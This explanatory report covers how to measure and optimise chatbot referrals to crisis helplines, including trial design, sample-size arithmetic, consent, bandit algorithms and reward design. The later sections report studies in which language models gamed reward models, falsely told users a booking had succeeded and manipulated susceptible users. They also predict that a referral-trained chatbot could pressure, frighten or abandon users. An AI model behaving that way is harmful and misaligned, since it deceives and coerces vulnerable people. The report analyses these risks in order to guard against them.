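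A company could use tagged numbers to check survey answers. If 10,000 people saw a tagged number and 1,600 told the chatbot they had called it, but the helpline received only 300 calls to it, most of those 1,600 answers must be wrong. The company could run this check once, without linking individual answers to calls, to learn how far to trust its later surveys.

### Comparing two referrals without denying anyone help

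A fair trial can compare two good referrals instead of comparing a referral with nothing. In one possible design, everyone immediately sees how to call or text a crisis line, in the same place on the screen. Half the users get the company's usual reply, and the other half get the same reply plus one question about what puts them off seeking help and an offer of an easier step. Anyone who seems to be in immediate danger gets emergency advice and doesn't enter the trial.

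The software should randomise people when they first qualify for a referral and show them the same version for the rest of the trial. If it randomised each conversation separately, one person could see both versions, and nobody could tell which one had led to a call. Each group has its own tagged phone number and text code. The main result is the share of people who have an answered contact lasting at least two minutes within seven days, with everyone counted in their original group.

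The helpline should count each phone number once, so that five calls from one person don't count as five completed referrals, and report only the total. It also needs to know about the trial beforehand. If one version brought in enough callers to lengthen the queue, people from both groups would find it harder to get through, and the trial would underestimate how many more people that version could bring to a counsellor.

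The number of people needed depends mostly on how small a gain the trial has to detect. For a two-group comparison with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the number in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. For a rise from 5% to 6%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 people in each group. About 408 people would complete the referral in one group and about 489 in the other, a difference of about 80.

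| Completion with the usual referral | Completion with the new one | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | About 630 |
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | About 8,150 |
| 16% | 17% | About 21,600 |
| 2.5% | 3% | About 16,800 |

The last row shows that if tagged numbers caught only half of all completed contacts, true rates of 5% and 6% would look like 2.5% and 3%, and the trial would need about twice as many people. A small app that sees 50 people in crisis a month could not run this trial alone. It could join with other apps, or test a larger change, such as having the helpline make the call.

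The trial should also record possible harms, such as how many users leave the conversation right after the referral. A version that led one more user in 100 to a counsellor but caused ten more to leave might not be an improvement.

### Consent and oversight

The two earlier trials handled consent differently. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to collect their posts and share them for research, and the company already tested different versions of the app on them. Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of the anonymous data. In the Dutch trial, a medical ethics committee approved the study first, and visitors then chose whether to take part, read an information page and gave consent.

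The Dutch approach respects people's choices better, but a consent form can hinder someone who needs help now, and it limits the trial to people willing to read it. The Koko approach includes nearly everyone, but few people who click "accept" when they install an app expect to take part in an experiment during a crisis. Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much users should know and whether research on people in crisis must offer more benefit for the same risk.

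A reasonable compromise is to tell all users in advance that the chatbot sometimes compares different ways of offering help, and to let them opt out in the settings. An independent ethics board should decide whether this is enough for each trial. This approach is easier to justify when both groups get the same contact details and experts don't know which version is better. A trial that made the number harder to find for half the users wouldn't meet those conditions. Researchers should always get separate consent before following up individuals or linking their records.

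Both teams also avoided delaying people who said they were very likely to seek help, and a new trial should do the same. It should also let independent monitors see the results early and stop the trial if one version is clearly doing harm.

Companies may prefer to skip all this and change the referral for everyone. That would expose every user to an untested version, and nobody would learn whether it was worse.

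### Whether reaching a human helps

Completion is a proxy outcome, used because it is easier to observe than the real aims, which are for people to suffer less and stay alive. A higher completion rate doesn't guarantee either. In the Kansas hospital trial, for example, the warm handoff got more patients to enrol with a quitline but didn't increase the proportion who stopped smoking.

The direct evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging but weak. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres at the start and end of their calls. Suicidality fell during the calls, and hopelessness and psychological pain fell further over the next few weeks. However, only 380 callers took part in the later assessment, and there was no comparison group. People often call at their worst moment, so many would have felt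 somewhat better later without the call.

On Koko, 79.2% of people who said they had used a crisis service rated the app's help as good, compared with 70.2% of those who said they hadn't. This is even weaker evidence, because they were rating the app, not the crisis service, and people inclined to please may both say they used a service and rate the app as good. ResourceBot's participants, many of whom knew crisis lines well, rated the lines as barely helpful.

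Researchers can't ethically stop suicidal people from calling a crisis line in order to see what happens. They could, however, use the random assignment in a referral trial. If a stronger referral leads more people to make contact, and that group is later less distressed, the difference in distress can be used to estimate the benefit:

benefit of contact = difference in average distress ÷ difference in completion rate

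Suppose that 5% of people complete the usual referral and 6% complete a stronger one, and that average distress a week later is 6.00 out of 10 in the first group and 5.98 in the second. The estimated benefit of making contact is 0.02 ÷ 0.01, or 2 points. We divide by 0.01 because the stronger referral led only one more person in 100 to make contact, and that person's benefit is spread across the whole group's average. The estimate applies only to people whom the stronger referral persuaded, not to those who would have called anyway.

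This method assumes that the stronger referral affects distress only by getting people to make contact, which may well be false. A kind question about what puts people off calling could comfort them even if they never call, or lead them to text a friend. If it lowered average distress by just 0.01 points in these ways, the true benefit of contact would be 1 point instead of 2. The trial by Cohen and colleagues is open to this problem, because the one-minute exercise may itself have made people feel less hopeless.

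A trial also needs many more people when the stronger referral raises completion only slightly. If distress scores typically varied by 2.5 points between people, detecting a difference of 0.02 points would take about 245,000 people in each group. If offering a live transfer raised completion from 5% to 25%, about 610 people in each group would be enough to detect the same benefit per contact. The bias would also shrink, because a stray effect of 0.01 points would add only 0.05 points to the estimated benefit. Researchers who want to know whether contact helps should therefore test the strongest referral they can offer, even if they plan to use a cheaper one later.

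### A minimum reporting standard

A company that publishes a completion rate should give enough detail to show readers what the rate leaves out. The example below uses invented results for the trial of two referrals.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The referral | A crisis line's phone number and text code, with or without a question about barriers |
| The starting group | 16,300 US adults who saw the referral in May, each counted once |
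| How the software chose them | An automatic system flagged them, and a check of 500 cases found that 30% were false alarms |
| What counted as completion | A counsellor answered within seven days of the referral, and the contact lasted at least two minutes |
| How the company knows | The helpline's totals for two tagged numbers and two text codes |
| Completion | 408 of 8,150 (5.0%) without the question, and 489 of 8,150 (6.0%) with it |
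| Uncertainty | A gain of 1.0 percentage point, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.7 |
| People who tried but didn't get through | 60 without the question, and 71 with it |
| What the count misses | People who dialled from memory, used another service or talked to someone they knew |
| Harms and costs | No detectable change in how many users left the conversation, or in the helpline's average wait |

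## How to train a model on completed handoffs

Developers usually train chatbots on how people rate the chatbots' replies, and the raters can't see whether a user later called anyone. No developer seems to have published a chatbot trained on completed referrals. The nearest published system chooses reminder emails about breast screening, and its reward is highest when a woman books or attends a mammogram. A chatbot developer could start the same way, with software that chooses among a few referral messages that people have written and checked. Training a model to write its own referrals is riskier, because it could learn to pressure users or exaggerate if that raises completion.

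### Why a good rating can hide a bad outcome

In ordinary preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. It gives each reply a score, *r*, so that:

P(a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% with a one-point lead. The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well.

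A rater who reads a referral has to guess whether it would work. The rater may prefer a warm paragraph followed by five helplines to a short question about what puts the user off calling. Training on that rating would then teach the model to write the paragraph, even if the question would get more people to call.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot that knew more about the products than its simulated customers did. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the television a customer chose had the resolution they needed. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

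The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people, who rated them almost equally right after the conversation (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once people learned whether their purchase met their needs, the rating for the version trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned the item, was 64% for the version trained on immediate feedback and 23% for the other.

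A rater of referrals could similarly learn whether the user called and reached a counsellor or closed the app and told nobody. But this outcome is much harder to simulate, because a simulator can look up a television's resolution but not whether a frightened person will make a call. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is tolerable because the chatbot's words can't distort the simulated result of a given decision. That argument works better for what happens on the call than for whether the person makes it.

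Expert raters don't remove the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling model trained using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward score kept rising, but the model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

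To fix this, they had another language model look for such habits every five training steps and write penalties for them. Each penalty a reply triggered took half a point off its reward, and the final benchmark score rose to 3.80. Without these penalties, training on whole conversations with a simulated patient did not prevent the problem.

### The nearest published systems

*Retrospective observational study applying reinforcement learning and behavioral science to mammography* (Frith and Deedat, 2026) describes the email system. Between 2020 and 2024, it emailed 156,954 women in two US health systems who were overdue for a mammogram. People wrote the emails, and the software chose which one to send and when. The software got the most reward when a woman took the actions closest to booking and attending, less when she opened an email or clicked a link, and a negative reward if she unsubscribed.

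Of the women who opened at least one email, 20.3% attended, or at least about 14% of everyone on the list. Both researchers worked for Lirio, the company behind the system. The study shows that software can learn from attendance records, but because it had no comparison group, it doesn't show that this gets more women screened.

Other health services rarely learn from what their messages achieve. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, examined research on missed appointments and poor adherence to treatment and found only three studies of systems that learned from the effects of their own outreach. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed others.

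One of the three studies randomly assigned 161,587 patients at Israeli hospitals to receive one of nine versions of a reminder text. Of the patients who got the best version, 14.2% missed their appointment, compared with 21.1% of those who got the standard text. The hospitals adopted the best version and ended the testing. A one-off test of wording can therefore be worth running before building a system that learns continuously, although these patients already had appointments and only needed a reason to keep them.

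In the second study, an Indian maternal health programme used past data to decide which women should get a call from a health worker, and engagement dropped about 30% less. But engagement meant listening to recorded health messages, not visiting a clinic. The third, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, tested daily texts adapted to readings from patients' electronic pill bottles. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than with no messages, but the trial had only 60 patients and no group that got non-personalized texts.

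### Letting software choose among a few messages

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a few options and gradually favours those that work. Suppose a developer has three approved referral messages. The software keeps a range of plausible completion rates for each message, based on the results so far. When a user needs a referral, the software draws a rate at random from each range and shows the message with the highest draw. It updates that message's range once the outcome is known.

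This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps testing messages whose poor results may be due to chance. If 6 of the first 100 people who saw one message completed the referral, and 3 of the first 100 who saw another did, the method would still pick the second message about one time in six when choosing between the two.

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) used Thompson sampling to choose daily texts about walking for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Over 24 weeks, estimated daily steps rose by 19% in the group that got texts chosen by the algorithm and by 1.6% in the group that got random texts.

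The difference is less impressive when measured in steps. The algorithm's group started lowest, at about 3,200 steps a day, and finished at about 3,800, while the random group went from about 3,700 to almost 3,760. The algorithm also chose "no message" much less often than random selection did, so some of the gain may have come from sending more texts.

Step counts also suit a bandit algorithm unusually well, because the result arrives within a day and nearly everyone takes some steps. If a referral has seven days to succeed, the software must choose messages for a week of users before the first users' results are final. With only 5% or 6% of users completing a referral, it will also take thousands of users to determine which of two similar messages works better.

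A contextual bandit also uses the person's situation, but its formula has to let the best message differ from person to person. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) models the expected result as the effect of the person's context plus the effect of the message. With that formula, the same message is best for everyone, because context raises or lowers the predictions for all messages equally. The model needs a separate effect for each combination of context and message to learn that people afraid of the police need a different message from people who think their problem is too small.

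Developers should also keep assigning some users at random. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) describes a system that runs bandits alongside ordinary random experiments and was tried with 1,100 users. The random group would show whether the bandit is helping and keep providing evidence about messages the bandit has mostly stopped using.

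### Learning from conversations that have already happened

A company may have thousands of logged referrals and want to know how a different policy would have done. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each possible reply. Comparing how often people called after each logged reply can mislead, because the old policy may have given some replies mostly to people who were unlikely to call.

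Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to choices that the old policy rarely made:

estimated completion rate = (1/n) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ

Here n is the number of users, xᵢ is the information the chatbot had about user i, and aᵢ is the reply it gave. π_new and π_old are the probabilities of that reply under the new and old policies, and yᵢ is 1 if the user completed the referral and 0 if not.

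In this invented log, the old chatbot asked 80% of reluctant users about barriers, but only 20% of willing ones.

| Users | Completed after the question | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reluctant users | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| 1,000 willing users | 30 of 200 (15%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
| Everyone, as logged | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |
| Everyone, after weighting | 10% | 8% |

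The question did better in both groups. It seems to put people off in the raw log only because the chatbot asked it mostly of reluctant users. We can estimate what would happen if the chatbot asked everyone by counting each reluctant user who got the question 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) and each willing one five times (1 ÷ 0.2). That gives (40 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) ÷ 2,000, or 10%.

The estimate depends heavily on a few people. If 20 of the willing users who got the question had completed the referral instead of 30, the estimate would be 7.5%, and the question would look harmful again. This dependence grows quickly in long conversations because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, that conversation counts 1,024 times. Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

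The company also needs to know the old probabilities, which are often unknown, according to *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025). The simplest solution is to record them from the start for a small set of choices, such as "ask about barriers" or "offer a text line". A small set works better than exact wording because free-text replies are nearly always unique, so the log would contain almost nothing to compare them with.

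Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, analysed a health coach this way, looking only at which tool it used and how detailed its answer was. Always using a tool had the highest estimated average reward, but it seemed to make the coach worse for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. The data came from seven people, so this is only an illustration of how an average can hide harm to one group.

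Missing outcomes need a second weight that counts each known result more when results for similar users are often missing. This works only if the recorded information explains why results are missing, which may not have been true of Koko's follow-up question.

Weighting doesn't always require data on named individuals. In the example above, a helpline could give each of the four combinations its own tagged number and report four totals. Those totals would be enough for the calculation, because everyone in a combination has the same weight. But a model that used dozens of personal details would need individual outcomes, and therefore consent to link records.

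### Training against simulated users

Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at the same conversation. Baldo and colleagues generated 16 replies to each prompt and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. A real person in distress gets only one reply to each message, so developers often use a language model to play the user.

The simulated user has to behave like a real one for this to help. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant against different simulators and tested the results with 283 people. An assistant trained against a model that had only been told to act like a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. An assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. In a separate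 benchmark, using a larger model to play the user brought no gain.

Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they were more polite than real customers and volunteered more information. A simulated user who answers a referral with "Thank you, I'll call now" would reward almost anything the chatbot wrote. The scripted user in the September 2026 audit was too difficult instead. It refused every referral, which would have taught a chatbot that no referral works.

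Before training against a simulator, a developer could check whether it reproduces known results. Simulated users should complete more referrals after Koko's barrier-reduction message than after a plain list, but those resembling ResourceBot's participants should hardly ever contact a crisis line. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the simulator responds realistically to new wording. Conversations with suicidal users would make better training data for it than ordinary chats, but they are among the most private records a company holds, and the simulator might repeat details from them. Developers would need consent to use them, or could instead pay people who have been through a crisis to write or act out conversations.

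Even with a good simulator, a reward that arrives only at the end doesn't show which reply mattered. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) addresses this by learning to divide the final reward among the turns. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) instead returns the simulated user to the same mental state after each reply and runs the conversation forward several turns. Such methods could credit a question about barriers even if the user didn't agree to text a friend until three messages later. But that credit would be based on how the simulated user responds, so the final test still has to involve real people.

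### Predicting completion from early signals

A developer who can't wait weeks to find out whether users completed a referral may instead base the reward on early signs that seem to predict completion, such as clicking a link, saying they will call or asking about opening hours. The developer could use data from past users to estimate the chance of completion from these signs. That estimate, which statisticians call a surrogate index, then serves as the training reward in conversations with new users.

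*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this method. For referrals, one is that knowing the wording of the referral doesn't help predict completion once we know the early signals and the user's circumstances. Another is that the link between early signals and completion is the same for past and new users. A more insistent message could easily break the first assumption by getting people to say "I'll call" just to end the discussion.

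Suppose a plain button gets 100 clicks and 50 calls, while a flashing one gets 200 clicks and 40 calls. Choosing the button with more clicks would mean ten fewer calls. Clicks would still look like a good predictor of calls, because with either button, people who click are much more likely to call than people who don't.

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, built an artificial example of this problem. Across individual users, the early signal correlated strongly (0.77) with the outcome that mattered. But the message with the best early signal had the worst final outcome, 50% below the result of choosing at random. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing messages as well as individuals. If the messages with the most clicks tend to have the fewest completions, the developer should stop using clicks as a reward. With only a handful of messages, this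 check can catch an obvious failure but can't show that the signal is safe.

Developers can also combine early and late results. The method in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) learns from intermediate results without assuming that they predict the final one perfectly. For a referral, the software could update its estimates a little after a click and more after an answered call.

### Two policies and three ways to score them

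Even with better data, developers still have to decide what to reward. In this invented example, 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users need human help. Policy A refers only the clearest cases, while policy B refers people much more readily.

| Result per 1,000 users | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 100 | 400 |
| Completed referrals | 30 | 60 |
| Completed by people who needed help | 28 | 35 |
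| Completed by people who didn't | 2 | 25 |
| Completion rate among those referred | 30% | 15% |

Training a model to maximise the completion rate would favour policy A, while training it to maximise the number of completed referrals would favour policy B. Neither score is enough to decide which policy is better, because B connects seven more people in need with a human but also sends 300 more people a referral and adds 23 conversations with people who didn't need one.

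Training on either score would also push a model toward even worse policies. A third policy that referred only the ten users who were already about to call might have a completion rate of 90%, while leaving more than 90 people in need without help. The count would be highest for a policy that referred everyone and kept pressing them until they called.

To choose between A and B, the developer has to decide how bad a needless referral is. Suppose 70 of A's referrals and 90 of B's went to people in need, so A made 30 needless referrals and B made 310. B reaches seven more people but makes 280 more needless referrals, so it is better only if reaching one person in need does more good than 40 needless referrals do harm. That may be an easy choice if the referral is a line of text that people can ignore, but it is harder if the referral frightens people or teaches them to stop mentioning their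 feelings.

Whether B is still better than A depends on the helpline's capacity. B produces 30 more calls than A. If the line is already full, those calls displace 30 others, and B does more harm than good if more than seven of the displaced callers needed help, as they probably would on a crisis line. If counsellors are free, the extra calls only take up some staff time.

### How a model could raise completion by harming people

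*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can easily learn to manipulate the source of its reward. The researchers trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers removed such conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

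In another task, simulated users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were open to such encouragement, it learned to recognise them and treated the others appropriately. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behaviour, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it. The study used small models and simulated users, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product.

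A reward for completed referrals would remove the incentive to invent a booking, because the clinic would have no record of the patient. But it could encourage a chatbot to mislead or pressure users into calling. The chatbot might tell a mildly anxious user that they are in serious danger, promise that a helpline never contacts the police, make users feel guilty for refusing, or refuse to keep talking until they have called. Each of these tactics could lead to a real call with a counsellor, so the helpline's totals would show only an improvement.

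A model could find the users most likely to give in, much as it found the 2%. Those users may depend most on the chatbot, and would be hurt most if it withdrew its support. No published experiment has trained a chatbot on completed referrals, so these are predictions from related work.

Commercial systems show that training for persuasion can work on real people. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a model to negotiate prices for an Alibaba travel business. Its reward combined human preferences, a language model's judgement and fixed rules, including some against overpromising. In a test on 9,653 real conversations, the model succeeded 5.9 percentage points more often than an older dialogue system. The rules may have kept the model honest, but the success rate doesn't measure whether customers felt pressured.

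Checks on a referral model should therefore cover how it persuades people as well as what they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on health, finance and public policy in three countries. A chatbot that threatens users but rarely changes what they believe or do would fail only the first test, and it should still not be sold.

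### A reward with limits

A better reward would give credit for reaching people in need and subtract something for each kind of harm:

reward = N × C − λ₁U − λ₂P − λ₃A

N is 1 if the person needed human help, and C is 1 if they completed the referral. U is 1 if the chatbot made a needless referral, P is 1 if it used pressure or deception, and A is 1 if it abandoned the user. Each λ sets the size of a penalty. Clinicians should judge need by reading a sample of conversations without knowing whether the person called, because they might otherwise assume that anyone who called needed help.

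Penalties alone may not be enough to stop a model from pressuring users. Suppose a completed referral is worth 1 point, the penalty for pressure is half a point, and pressure raises completion from 5% to 10%. Pressure then earns the model an average of 0.05 extra points per conversation. If the automatic judge detects only one pressuring reply in 20, the average penalty is 0.025 points, so training will still favour pressure. The developer can raise the penalty, but the model may then learn forms of pressure that the judge never detects.

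The developer should therefore also set limits that the model must stay within, however much the completion rate rises, and have people who played no part in the training check those limits before release. The figures here are invented starting points.

| Limit | What counts as a breach | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Needless referrals | Clinicians judge that the user didn't need the service | 100 per 1,000 users |
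| Pressure | The chatbot exaggerates danger, hides a real drawback, uses guilt or keeps pressing after a refusal | 1 per 1,000 referral conversations |
| Abandonment | The chatbot ends the conversation or makes further help depend on a call | 1 per 1,000 referral conversations |

Policy B would exceed the first limit because it makes 310 needless referrals. The developer could then look for a version between A and B that reaches more than 28 people in need while making fewer than 100 needless referrals.

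Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a breach of the other two limits to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a model targets only 2% of users, those 3,000 conversations will include about 60 with those users, and finding no breach in 60 is compatible with a rate of up to 5% in that group. Reviewers should therefore read many more conversations with users who seem isolated or dependent on the chatbot, and report those results separately.

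Not everyone who could talk to a human benefits from it. In a study of 679 smokers and vapers by Albers, Melo and colleagues, users of a stop-smoking chatbot had a 20% chance of getting feedback from a person between sessions. The feedback kept more people in the programme, but according to a model fitted to the data, giving none was better in some situations. An AI can't learn to recognise those situations if its reward counts every human contact as a success. For referrals that aren't urgent, it would be useful to add a later measure of how the person is doing to the reward.

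### The case for using outcomes only in evaluation

Some developers may conclude that they should use completion to evaluate a chatbot but never to train it. The best argument for this is that a measure stops being an independent check once a model has learned to maximise it. Liang and colleagues also measured whether products met customers' needs, so they could see that satisfied customers were making bad purchases. Baldo and colleagues kept a separate benchmark, which showed that their counselling model was getting worse. A company that both trains and evaluates its chatbot on completion may see only improvement, even if the chatbot is getting worse.

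This argument is stronger for crisis chatbots, because one that learns to frighten people could put them off seeking help for years, a worse harm than losing the price of a television to a misleading shopping chatbot. Ozolcer and Bae recommend that developers proceed cautiously by leaving the language model unchanged, estimating from logged outcomes which of a few options to choose, and then using those estimates to decide what to release.

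Even if outcomes are kept out of training, the chatbot will still learn from ratings, which can reward a referral that looks caring but gets nobody to call. And a company that tests five messages and keeps the one with the most completed referrals is already optimising for completion, only more slowly. But a person has read all five messages, so someone will have seen any threat or false promise in them.

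It therefore makes sense to use completion as a reward for software that learns which human-written message to show, while people remain responsible for what the messages say. Training a model to write its own messages for the same reward should wait until a simulator has predicted the results of several real trials, reviewers can reliably spot pressure, and the company has another outcome it keeps out of the training, such as users' distress a few weeks later.
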